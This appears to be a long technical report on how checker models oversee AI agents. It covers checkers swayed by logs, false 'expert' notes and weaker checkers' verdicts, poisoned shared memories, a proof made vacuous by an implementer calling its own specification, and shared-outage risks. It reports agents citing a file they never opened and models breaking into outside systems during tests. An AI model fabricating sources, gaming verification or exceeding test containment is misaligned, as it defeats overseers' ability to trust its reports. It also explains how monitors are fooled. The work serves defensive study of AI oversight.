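Here v and t measure how strongly the frames and the text favour acceptance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns v + t into a probability. If t is 3, an 18% chance of accepting a clip becomes 82%, but a 0.25% chance becomes only about 5%. Results on real videos of unmistakable actions, such as applying lipstick, partly fit this pattern. A log naming the wrong action raised false approvals by at most 20 percentage points. But when the video showed the requested action and the log named another, acceptance fell from 80–89% to 0–21%. Text can therefore override clear frames, at least when it gives the checker a reason to reject.

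The closed models were no better than Qwen3-VL-8B at judging the frames alone, so Xu conjectures that they resisted the log because their training had taught them to give such text less weight. The evidence for the two strongest models is thin, because cost limited Xu to 34 failed clips for GPT-5.5 and ten for Claude Opus 5.

Claude Opus 5 was also somewhat susceptible. In another test, checkers decided whether two shots showed the same person in the same clothes. Without notes, Opus accepted all 17 matching pairs. When given production notes that included the false claim that the second shot used a new character, it accepted 76%. With the false notes, GPT-5.4-mini still accepted all 17, while Qwen3-VL-32B accepted none.

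### A repair loop that reports perfect results

Many systems send rejected work back to the actor for another attempt. Xu simulated such a loop with the 36 failed clips and the plainer log. Qwen3-VL-8B checked each clip. When it rejected one, an agent could add narration, run another check or switch to another labelled clip made from the same prompt, which stood in for generating a new one. The loop ran for up to four rounds.

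The agent could have added narration that might have persuaded the checker, but it generated a new clip every time. By the end, the checker had passed all the clips, but human labelers found the requested event in only 28% of them. The checker had approved 72% of the failed clips before the agent could make any repairs.

A better agent could not have fixed this. Because the loop never returns to a clip that the checker has accepted:

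highest possible true pass rate = 1 − share of failed clips accepted at the first check

With 72% accepted at the first check, the limit is 28%. Showing the checker only the frames, which Xu calls least-privilege judging, raised the true pass rate to 86%. It also tripled the cost, because the system had to replace the failed clips instead of approving them. The faulty version would therefore have looked better to anyone monitoring only the checker's pass rate and the cost.

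### Verdicts that pass from one checker to the next

Some systems save money by running a cheap checker during the work and a stronger one at the end. Xu simulated this by adding the 8B model's verdict on each clip to the log that the 32B model read. The 32B model's false approval rate rose from 25% to 69%, close to the 8B model's 72%.

Xu describes this inheritance with a formula:

final false-approval rate = a + p(1 − a)b

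Here a is the stronger checker's own false-approval rate, b is the weaker checker's, and p is the chance that a "pass" from the weaker checker turns the stronger one's rejection into an approval. Xu sets a at 8%, the 32B model's rate when given only the frames. The observed 69% then implies that p is 92%. If a is instead 25%, the model's rate when given the plain log, p is about 81%. In both cases, the stronger model usually adopted the weaker one's mistake. Both were Qwen models, so the result does not show whether a checker from another vendor would have done so as often.

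Letting the final checker gather its own evidence does not fully protect it from being swayed by someone else's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four checkers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The checkers could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers first recorded each checker's verdict, then repeated the review with an added sentence falsely saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the checker and the task.

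In one case, a checker confirmed that all 200 rows had reached a new database, then marked the job as failed because of a note giving an expert's supposed verdict. About 67% of Sonnet's overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus's followed this pattern, in which the model investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight checkers more often stopped investigating too early or made up a reason to agree.

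Most of these errors would cause delays at a gate. On four of the five sets of tasks, the notes more easily turned correct approvals into rejections than correct rejections into approvals. A note attributed to another AI checker had a substantial effect, but less than one attributed to an expert.

Earlier verdicts are sometimes right, so a checker that ignores them misses some corrections. Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet not to defer to previous reviews. With that line, the notes overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but they also corrected 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Only about a third of all the corrections came from a better investigation, and in the rest the checker was right mainly because the note was right.

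In Xu's experiment, a tool log mostly failed to sway Claude models, but here an expert's verdict often swayed them. The results do not conflict, because the models and tasks differed. Still, a company should not assume that a checker that ignores one kind of record will ignore another.

### Reports from a model that read the source

A checker often receives another model's conclusion without the material behind it. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this with a chain of models. A worker model read a short fictional passage and answered a question about it. In some trials, an attacker then persuaded the worker of the wrong answer. The worker wrote a report for an aggregator model, which produced the final answer without seeing the passage or the attack.

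The five aggregators came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker. When the attacker had misled the worker, they repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. When Wang and Mannby also gave them the passage, they again made no errors in 780 trials, even though the attacker misled the workers as often as before.

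The passages were fictional, so the aggregators had no other information to compare with the report. A careful person would have had the same difficulty, so the aggregators' near-total failure does not show that they accept reports too readily. The experiment shows that a strong model cannot correct a report without the evidence to do so, and that using a different vendor's model makes no difference.

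Real systems usually offer more clues, but a summary can leave them out. Wang and Mannby also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 180 questions about a collection of files to which they had added false records that a careful reader could recognise as suspect. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it noted the warning sign every time and adopted the false claim only once. When it delegated the reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku's summary mentioned the warning sign in only 96 cases, and Opus adopted the false claim in 75 of the 180.

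Missing warnings seem to explain part of this increase. Opus adopted the false claim in 54 of the 84 cases (64%) where the summary left out the warning, and in 21 of the 96 cases (22%) where the summary included it. Wang and Mannby did not control which summaries included the warning, so the difference might have another cause. With another type of false record, Haiku left out the warning even more often, but Opus's errors were no more common when the warning was missing.

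Opus 5 never accepted the false claim when its helper was another copy of Opus 5, so delegation alone did not cause the problem. Opus also appears to have stopped some of Haiku's errors, because Haiku working alone adopted the false claim in 136 cases. But Opus with Haiku as its helper was still much less reliable than Opus reading the files itself.

A smaller test tried two simple defences. Without either, the false claim got through in 15 of 40 runs. It got through in 3 of 40 when the checker required the helper to quote the original record, and in 1 of 40 when the checker had only a general warning that the files might be unreliable. The difference between the two defences could easily be due to chance. The warning worked much better here than Xu's instruction did with the open-weight video checkers, so the value of a warning probably depends on the model and the task.

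### False facts in shared notes and memories

A team of models can answer a question correctly and still leave false information for later models. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team different information about a patient or a disaster. One agent's information and some of the team's shared notes were misleading. The teams answered the immediate question correctly 64.7% of the time on average, but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. The records they produced scored 43.1% on a measure that rewarded keeping true facts and removing false ones.

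Teams could often answer correctly because the question did not depend on the false facts. In the medical tests, those facts appeared in 14% to 19% of explanations for correct answers and 61% to 72% of those for wrong answers. A checker that reviewed only the answer would rightly have approved a correct answer, but the false facts would have stayed in the record.

Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the team had answered correctly but false information remained in the record. They then asked a model to use each record for the broader task of writing a clinical plan covering diagnosis and treatment. In 43% of cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on accurate information. Some plans might have differed anyway, since models often give different answers to open-ended questions, but the result suggests that an error can stay hidden until a later task depends on it.

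The order in which agents read things also mattered. When agents read the shared notes before discussing their own evidence, accurate notes helped them little and false notes made their answers worse.

A memory of past successes can make a false claim more persuasive. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied teams that save records of the tasks they answer correctly and consult those records later. A malicious member helped the team solve an earlier task but also added a false claim to the discussion. The system saved the whole discussion as a success, although the false claim had contributed nothing to the correct answer.

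Ahn and Chang measured how often the team then changed a correct answer to the attacker's preferred wrong one. On questions about common misconceptions, this happened 18.1% of the time when the malicious member only made the claim during the current discussion. It happened 60.2% of the time when the claim was in the team's memory and the malicious member was absent, and 79.5% of the time when the claim was in memory and the malicious member also made it in the discussion. The agents resisted better on reasoning problems, where they could work out the answer again themselves.

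These results come from a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a simple memory that returned whole discussions. The effect depends heavily on how the memory is built. With a memory system that selects and organises past experience, the stored claim alone misled the team on misconceptions 13.9% of the time, compared with 25.3% for a claim made directly. An actor and a checker that consult the same memory can still both retrieve the same false claim, and the label "successful" gives neither a reason to question it.

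### A proof that compares a definition with itself

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how a valid formal proof can still fail to provide an independent check, even though the program that checks the proof is unaffected by who wrote the claim or how confident they sounded. The study used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that proves whether a program meets a stated condition.

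One model, the specifier, read the entry criteria for a clinical trial and turned them into a formal definition of an eligible patient. A second model, the implementer, read the same text separately and wrote a program to decide who was eligible. The implementer knew which variables the definition used, such as age and body mass index, but not the limits the definition set on them. The verifier then tried to prove that the program would always give the same answer as the definition. A proof was therefore supposed to show that two separate readings agreed.

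With GPT-4.1 mini as specifier and the weaker GPT-4.1 nano as implementer, the proof succeeded for 14.3% of the documents. In one of these cases, the implementer's program called the specifier's definition and returned the answer, with no eligibility rules of its own. The verifier had therefore proved only that the definition agreed with itself, and the proof would have succeeded even if the definition were wrong.

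The shortcut also hid a disagreement. The implementer wrote in a program comment that it had found no numerical limits on age or body mass index in the text. If it had based the program on that reading, the proof would have failed unless the definition also accepted everyone.

Removing this case lowered the agreement rate to 13.2%. It was the only such case across four pairs of models, all from OpenAI, so it shows that the failure can happen but not that it is common. Maji found it by searching for a direct call to the definition, which could have missed a program that copied the definition in a less obvious way.

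A shared specification can make the check nearly as uninformative, even without a shortcut. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and the proof succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. In the later version, two separate instances of GPT-4.1 mini each read the original text, and the proof succeeded for only 59.3% of documents. The sets of documents differed in size, so the comparison is not exact. If the shared list had contained the wrong age limit, both models would have used it and the proof would still have succeeded.

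Maji also tested the definitions by altering them and confirming that the proofs then failed. In the version with the shared list, the verifier caught every alteration, so this common quality test did not reveal that the two models had started from the same facts.

### Faults that appear only in the trace

Hiding all of the actor's records from the checker would remove these risks but create others. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes an agent that gets an error when it tries to read a PDF report, then gives a specific answer that cites the report. The trace shows that the agent never opened the file, but someone who reads only the answer sees a plausible claim with a source.

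In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) hid details of existing traces and measured how this affected checkers' verdicts. Where checkers had been correct with the full trace, they gave a wrong verdict or no usable verdict in 31.0% of cases when several steps were merged into one, 30.9% when they saw only the result of work done by another agent, and 20.3% when older history was removed.

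Whether a checker gives a wrong verdict or no verdict matters at a gate, because the gate can refer an undecided case to a person. When steps were merged, checkers that judged the trace directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the previously correct cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Checkers that first had to identify their evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. The second approach produced fewer errors but would leave many more cases for people to decide.

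Restoring the hidden details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested two models on two benchmarks to find out how much of this recovery came from asking again. Asking again without new information recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring only the names and order of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the full record, including what the tools returned, recovered 74% to 83%.

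These results are compatible with Xu's because the checkers answered different questions. Sheshanarayana and Goli mostly asked about the agent's conduct, such as whether a step was correct or a series of actions was safe, for which the trace is the natural evidence. Xu asked what a video showed, which a log of tool calls cannot establish. When Xu asked about the process instead, such as whether the agent had written a plan before generating the clip, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 89% to 100% of the questions correctly from the log alone.

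A checker can usually judge a result better by inspecting it directly than by reading the other model's logs. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer applications, compared two automatic checkers with human reviewers on 120 tasks. A language model that used the agent's trace to find the relevant steps agreed with the reviewers on 95 tasks, while a program that read the final state of the application agreed with them on 113. The program may have done better partly because its developers had written fixed rules for these tasks, but it could also inspect things that never appeared on the screen.

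In the insurer's case, a checker needs the trace to find out whether the agent saw the warning and ignored it, and the mailing service's count to find out whether 5,000 letters went out.

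## Shared hosting and shared test environments

An actor and a checker can read separate evidence and still stop working at the same time if both depend on one cloud region, network provider or AI gateway (a service that passes a company's requests to several vendors' models). Neither model's context shows this dependence. The shared component often belongs to a supplier's supplier, so the customer may not know about it unless a contract requires disclosure.

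### The Google Cloud and Cloudflare outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, an outage at Google Cloud also took down AI services at Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for other companies. In an incident report reproduced by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, Google traced the outage to Service Control, a program that reads each customer's quotas and policies from a data store in its own region. Engineers had added a quota check to the program on 29 May and released it region by region, a standard precaution against bad code. The gradual release didn't expose the fault because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release.

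According to the extracts from Google's report that Willison (2025) published, a policy change with blank fields entered the system at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it processed the blank fields. Separate regions protect customers when one region's machines break down, but they did not help here because every region received the same bad data.

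Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). Many services still returned errors for about three hours (Tauschek, 2026, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*). BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status system depended on the affected cloud.

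Cloudflare's staff saw the first failures at 10:52, seven minutes after the policy change. Many Cloudflare products get settings and user identities from a data store called Workers KV, part of which ran on an outside cloud. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, do not name the provider, but ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, traced the problem to Google Cloud. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, as did every request to the AI models that Cloudflare hosts, and errors at its AI gateway peaked at 97%. A company that sent its actor's and checker's requests through that gateway could have lost both, even if the two model vendors' services were working.

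Workers KV had previously used two outside storage providers. Keeping them in sync was difficult, and earlier in 2025 Cloudflare cut back to one, knowing that this increased the risk. It could not switch the old provider back on during the outage because the infrastructure was gone and the code no longer worked properly. Cloudflare afterwards built a second store of its own, as Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*.

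In the original two-provider design, the second provider was good protection against an outage but offered little protection against a wrong value. Each part of the system read only from the provider it had found to be faster, unless that provider failed or slowed down. These reads never compared the two copies, so a difference between them could last indefinitely. The new design compares them and copies the newer value over the older one. This repairs a missed update, but if the newest value is wrong, it spreads the error to both stores.

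The fault in Google's Service Control was easy to find because it crashed the program. The defective code had already been in place for two weeks without anyone noticing. If the program had read a blank field as "no limit" instead of crashing, every region might have applied the wrong policy while all the services appeared healthy.

### When the checker does not answer

If a gate cannot reach its checker, it can hold the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Cloudflare's products did both. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal systems, refused every login that depended on a user's identity, and another product, which filters staff internet traffic, blocked connections it could not check. But Cloudflare's engineers turned off part of the checking in Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots, so that visitors could continue. Bots still failed the test, but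 a token issued to someone who had passed could be used more than once, which gave attackers a possible way through.

Failing closed can also lock out the people trying to fix the problem. Customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and an emergency override for disconnecting its network software failed because it also relied on Workers KV. After 77 minutes, engineers began working to relax some of the rules that required a user's identity. Companies are likely to face the same pressure to relax their rules if a checker is down for hours, so it is better to decide in advance which actions can wait. Deleting the March backup can wait until tomorrow, but a change to a hospital drug order might be too urgent, and a person may have to review it instead.

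Hosting the actor and checker separately may not reduce unchecked work. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. The table compares independent outages with outages that always affect both.

| | Separate hosting | Shared hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Both are working | 98.01% | 99% |
| Actor works but checker is down | 0.99% | 0% |
| Both are down | 0.01% | 1% |

With shared hosting, the actor never runs without its checker, so nothing gets through unchecked even if the gate fails open. If the gate fails closed, shared hosting also lets the actor get slightly more work done. Separate hosting is much more valuable for a fallback checker, which takes over when the usual one is down. If each checker is down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, the company has no checker 0.01% of the time, instead of 1% with shared hosting.

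Real outages are often partial, which weakens the case for shared hosting. On 23 July 2026, a failed network maintenance job at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in one region. The provider's automatic defences against hostile traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI (2026) reported errors in ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex, its API and image-moderation requests. An outage like this might stop a moderation check while some of the work it is meant to check continues. Similarly, at Cloudflare, remote sessions already in progress failed to save logs of the commands people entered.

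A fallback can also weaken the check without stopping it. Suppose a GPT model normally reviews a Claude actor's work, and the gateway sends reviews to Claude whenever GPT is unavailable. The gate still receives approvals, but Claude is now reviewing Claude's work. The gate should record which model gave each approval so that staff can later recheck those given by the fallback. Actions held during an outage also need their evidence rechecked before they run, because the facts may have changed.

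### The overlapping outages of September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Some early accounts blamed a cloud or network company that all three might use. But Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

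The causes in the table come from company statements in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic's start time is the time of its first notice, which Pulsetic copied in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The times for Grok and the time OpenAI closed its incident come from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). All times are Pacific.

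| Company | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:00 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m., incident closed at 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google listed no incident that day on its public Gemini status page, according to Tauschek.

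Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity from SpaceX at two of the sites that SpaceX also uses for Grok, for $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The agreement makes a common cause possible for the Claude and Grok outages, but neither company confirmed one. SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them. Anthropic did not say whether its trouble was related, and its spokesperson, quoted in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages*, named no outside provider. The following day, Xinhua reported that public information had not confirmed a cause common to all three services.

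Services that share no equipment can also fail together if users of a failed service move to another. Suppose three services of equal size each run at 60% of capacity. If two fail and all their users switch to the third, its load rises to 180% of capacity. Software that automatically repeats failed requests adds further load. OpenAI (2026) described this effect within its own systems after an outage on 3 February, when repeated requests increased the load and slowed recovery in one region.

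OpenAI's trouble in September began more than an hour after the other two outages, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. Shifting demand might have contributed, but the idea that there was a rush of new users is only speculation. If demand did contribute, a fallback in a different data centre would not have been enough to protect a company. It would have needed reserved capacity, and testing the fallback on a quiet day would not have revealed the weakness.

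The effects also reached products built on these models. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) reports that the maker of the coding tool Cursor warned of failed agent turns because of the trouble at Anthropic. An agent that stops halfway may already have changed something. If the insurer's agent had sent 3,000 of its 5,000 letters before an outage, restarting from the beginning would send 3,000 duplicates.

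### When laboratories use the same testing firm

AI companies also share outside testers, such as Irregular, which runs security tests for more than one laboratory. In August 2026, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular after a Meta model broke into another company's systems. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular.

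The two statements show that Meta and Google used the same tester, but not that the same mistake caused both incidents. Irregular may have used one faulty setup twice, or there may have been two unrelated faults. A firm that runs many of the industry's tests will be involved in many of the industry's accidents, even if it is no more careless than its competitors. For example, if one firm ran 70% of all such tests and every tester had the same accident rate, two unrelated accidents would both involve that firm 49% of the time.

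Anthropic disclosed misconfigured evaluations of its own in July 2026. They belong with the other two cases only if Irregular ran them, which the misconfiguration alone does not show.

An isolated test environment is supposed to keep a model's actions away from real systems. If two laboratories use the same faulty environment, both tests can go wrong even if their models are different. The Meta and Google incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether the models themselves tend to fail together. The incidents also concern containment, so they do not show that Irregular's test scores were wrong.

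A scoring error would be harder to discover than an intrusion. When a model enters another company's systems, that company has a reason to investigate and may find records of what happened. If a test misses a dangerous behaviour and the model passes, nobody outside the test sees anything unusual.

Suppose a bank chooses an actor from one laboratory and a checker from another, partly because both did well in the same firm's tests. If those tests never included stale records, both models could have excellent scores and still approve actions based on stale records. Repeating the tests would not reveal this problem. To find out how the models handle stale records, the bank would need tests that somebody else designed or its own cases that include such records.

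## Giving the checker its own evidence

A checker can avoid the actor's upstream faults only by using a source those faults have not reached. An independent tool call is a query the checker itself makes to such a source. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a separate source reduced false approvals more than a separate model did. The researchers knew which sources were separate because they had built them, but a company has to find this out about its own systems.

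### What makes a tool call independent

Whether a call is independent depends on who writes the query, which credentials and connector it uses, which upstream record it reads, and how fresh that record is.

The checker's query can contain the actor's mistake. Suppose the actor reports that backup 4417 is a newer copy of the customer database. If the checker looks up 4417, it will find a complete backup, even if 4417 is a copy of a different database. A better query is based on the company's rule and searches for any newer, complete copy of the customer database. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, describes a system that tracks where the values in sensitive tool calls came from. Such a record could show that the checker copied its search term from the actor.

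The checker's query must also cover the deciding fact. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) argues that evidence should be current and should concern the exact target of the action. In its tests, agents sometimes retrieved relevant information but acted without the decisive piece. The checker in the backup example wrote its own query, but it checked whether the inventory listed an April backup when it needed to check whether the backup still existed.

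A tool's credentials determine which records it can read, and its connector determines how it requests them. If the actor and checker share an account that cannot open the deletion log, neither can use that log to detect a deletion. In the backup example, the two models used different interfaces, but separate accounts and connectors would not have helped because both interfaces read the same inventory.

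The checker's call therefore failed the third test. It also failed the fourth, because the inventory was last refreshed before the clean-up job ran. A call can pass the third test and still fail the fourth. If the company kept a second inventory, compiled separately from the storage system each night, it would be a different record but just as out of date.

A direct listing of the files in storage would have passed all four tests and shown that the April backup was gone. But a listing proves only that a file exists. To check whether the company could recover its data from a backup, somebody would have to restore it and inspect the result, which might take hours.

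### Recording where a result came from

Models can apply these tests only if tool results include the necessary information. Zheng and colleagues recommend attaching five fields to every result. The table shows their values for the search API's answer in the backup example.

| Field | What it records | Search API's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | Which piece of evidence this is | Inventory entry for the April backup |
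| Upstream origin | The record or system it derives from | Nightly backup inventory |
| Time observed | When the source last observed the fact | Last night's refresh |
| Completeness | Whether any expected fields are missing | Nothing missing |
| Health | Whether the source is working normally | Normal |

The last two fields would have looked fine, because the inventory was working as designed. Only the origin and the time would have revealed the problem. The time must be when the inventory last read the storage system. If the API recorded the time of the query instead, a stale entry would appear only seconds old.

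Zheng and colleagues also propose that checks with the same lineage should count as one failure domain, a group of components that a single fault can affect together. The dashboard and the search API would then count as one check, however many models read them. This rule is slightly too strict, since a second model can still correct a misreading of the shared record, but undercounting checks is safer than overcounting them.

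### What a lineage record cannot prove

Two results with different recorded origins may still depend on something that nobody recorded. Bara's examples are separate datasets that sample the same population and separate sensors exposed to the same environmental noise. A lineage record can establish that one report came from another, but not that two reports have no common cause.

The record may also be false. A supplier that earns more by appearing independent has a reason to hide a shared source. Digital signatures can prove which system produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but they do not show that it is correct. A misconfigured sensor can validly sign a wrong reading, and the backup inventory could have signed its stale entry.

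Suppliers may also have honest reasons for secrecy, such as a confidential contract with a data provider. Bara suggests that two suppliers might be able to prove that their sources do not overlap without naming them, but leaves the method as an open problem. Zheng and colleagues' system receives correct lineage labels and does not discover lineage or detect forgeries itself, so their results show what a gate can do with accurate lineage, not how easily a company could obtain it.

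### Counting sources instead of models

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gate that counts the separate sources behind the models' conclusion and ignores how many models agree. Its main example is a database that runs on three machines. The primary accepts changes, and the other two keep copies. The primary stops answering queries, and an agent proposes promoting one of the copies to replace it.

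Promotion restores service if the primary has crashed, but it could leave two machines accepting conflicting changes if a network fault has only cut the primary off from the agent. Unanswered queries fit both explanations, so five models that all cite them provide no more evidence than one. The gate therefore requires evidence from three failure domains: the database's ordinary query path, a separate management connection to the machine, and a store that records which machine is currently the primary.

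Models propose arguments from signed observations, and a fixed program checks each step against rules that the operators wrote. The program then finds the largest set of complete arguments that have no source in common. Suppose three observations come from three different sources. One argument uses observations 1 and 2, another uses 2 and 3, and a third uses 1 and 3. Every pair of arguments shares a source, so the program counts only one argument.

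If the gate requires k valid arguments with no common sources, it can tolerate false reports from up to k − 1 failure domains. A valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false observation, so k such arguments for a false conclusion would require false reports from at least k domains.

When D domains each give a false report with probability p, and do so independently, the chance that k or more are wrong is:

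Σ C(D, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)ᴰ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to D

C(D, j) is the number of ways to choose j domains from D. With three domains that are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance is about 0.7% if the gate requires two domains and about 0.01% if it requires three. But the formula leaves out common causes, such as a shared power supply or a defect in the same firmware, which He and Yu count as a separate risk. A common fault that affects 1% of decisions would be a far larger risk than the 0.01%.

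A second test protects against acting on the wrong explanation. The gate keeps each explanation on the operators' list until enough separate domains contradict it, and allows only actions that would be safe under every remaining explanation. If no proposed change qualifies, the gate gathers more evidence without changing anything, or asks a person. In the database example, it would query the other two domains before allowing a promotion.

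He and Yu tested the gate on 36 incidents they wrote themselves, 31 of which satisfied its assumptions. With scripted agents, a majority vote of five allowed unsafe actions in 6 of the 31, the same number as a single agent. The first version of the gate allowed an unsafe action in one, because the system under repair changed between two rounds of evidence and the gate combined old observations with new ones. After He and Yu corrected this, the gate allowed none and still resolved all nine incidents that had a safe remedy. Because one of the test incidents had prompted the correction, they wrote 12 new ones, and the gate made no unsafe decisions on those either.

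They then used real language models on the 36 incidents, with five repetitions for each of three setups: one Claude Sonnet, five copies of Sonnet, and a mix of five Claude and GPT agents. The gate allowed no unsafe actions in the 465 runs that satisfied its assumptions. The single Sonnet resolved 43 of 45 fixable cases for $5.20, while the five Sonnets resolved all 45 for $22.27. The mixed team also resolved all 45, so using two vendors brought no further benefit, partly because the fixed program decides what passes and the models only make proposals. The experiment is weak evidence of how well models from two vendors would check each other without such a program.

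The gate was much less safe when its assumptions were false. It allowed unsafe actions in 47 of 75 runs across the five remaining incidents, whose faults included a source assigned to the wrong failure domain and a list of explanations that omitted the true one. Every argument also shares the operators' rules. In another test, one rule was wrong, and Sonnet happened not to use it in any of 20 runs. When He and Yu added a program that completed the models' unfinished arguments, the program applied the wrong rule, and the gate allowed the unsafe action all 20 times.

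They also tried the gate on a working PostgreSQL database cluster. It approved a promotion when the primary had failed and withheld approval when only the network had failed. However, the cluster's own software already prevented two primaries in every trial, and He and Yu acknowledge that an ordinary rule-based controller reading the same three signals would have made the same promotion. The test machines all shared one virtual machine and operating-system kernel, so the trial could test separation only for the faults the researchers injected.

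### Choosing checks by cost

Reading a separate source for every action can be expensive, and sending every action to a person defeats the purpose of automation. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that chooses among 37 combinations of checks based on information available at the time, such as the age of the actor's evidence and whether each source appears healthy. Checking the shared data costs 1 unit, reading the separate copy costs 3, using an automatic guard in the target system costs 2, and having a person decide costs 10.

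The table shows results on the held-out test scenarios, as percentages of all scenarios. In the remaining scenarios, the gate blocked the action.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Completed safely without a person | Sent to a person | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Same model three times, shared data | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Two models, shared data | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% | 2.00 |
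| One model, separate copy | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Controller on a similar budget | 5.7% | 45.3% | 16.6% | 3.37 |
| Controller with a 5% risk target | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 4.96 |
| Guard, then separate copy | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% | 8.82 |

Asking one model once about the separate copy of the data led to half as many unsafe actions as asking it three times about the shared data, and both options cost 3 units. The controller did better still by spending money where the evidence looked weak. With a 5% risk target, it allowed unsafe actions in 1.9% of scenarios and safely completed 38.2% without involving a person.

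The 1.9% is a share of all scenarios, including the many that the controller blocked or sent to a person. About 5% of the actions it carried out were unsafe. The study also assumes that people always decide correctly, which favours any method that refers many cases to them. When Zheng and colleagues set the target risk at 1% or 2%, there was too little calibration data to show that the controller could meet it, so the controller sent essentially everything to a person.

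The controller also had trouble with faults it had not seen in training. When trained without examples of ambiguous commits, where it is unclear whether an action has already taken effect, it allowed unsafe actions in 26% of those scenarios. When trained without examples of partial updates, it allowed them in 16%. When trained without examples of stale shared data, the fault in the backup example, it referred every such case to a person, which was safe but automated nothing. A risk limit measured on last year's incidents may not hold for a new kind of fault.

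Giving the actor independent evidence helps, but it does not replace a gate. Zheng and colleagues took 192 unsafe proposals and let the actor reconsider each one after reading more data. The proposals were still unsafe 92.2% of the time when the actor reread the shared data, and 69.8% of the time when it read the separate copy.

### When the facts change after the check

Even when a checker reads a separate, accurate and up-to-date source, the action can still be wrong if the evidence changes after the check. In 36 trials of their live database study, Zheng and colleagues had a second program change the database after the gate's last check but before the action. Every gate that relied only on models, including the one that read the database directly, let the same 12 unsafe changes through because all the models had read the evidence before it changed.

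The remedy is to make the check part of the action. A database transaction groups several steps so that no other program can interfere between them. When a guard tested some of the conditions in a separate step beforehand, 16 unsafe changes got through. When it tested the same conditions inside the transaction that made the change, nine got through, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All nine violated conditions that the guard did not cover, such as a revoked approval.

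The full guard, which tested every condition inside the transaction, allowed no unsafe changes in 216 trials covering late changes, stale data and other faults. It safely completed 81.0% of the tasks. Two models with a separate reading and the partial guard allowed unsafe changes in 2.8% of trials and safely completed only 41.2% of tasks. Adding models brought no measurable benefit, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the full guard wherever the system can test every condition.

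Late changes are rarer in ordinary use than in the forced trials. With random delays, they occurred between check and action in 4 of 20 trials, and even those trials had a change scheduled close to the action. If relevant changes happen at random at an average rate of λ, and a time t passes between the observation and the action, the chance that something has changed is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose one relevant change happens a day on average. The separate reading and its two model calls took about six seconds in the live study, so the chance that the evidence is out of date after that time is less than 0.01%. If the action waits four hours for a person's approval, the chance is 15%. The time t starts when the source observed the fact, so evidence from an inventory refreshed ten hours ago has a 34% chance of being out of date even if the checker acts at once.

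In the backup example, the storage system could confirm that the April file exists and delete the March file in one transaction. It would have to look for the April file directly, because a guard that relied on the inventory would still be wrong, even if it ran at the moment of deletion. The storage system can't easily test whether the April backup would restore properly. Nine of the 48 task templates in the main experiment had no guard, so some conditions will always need a check beforehand.

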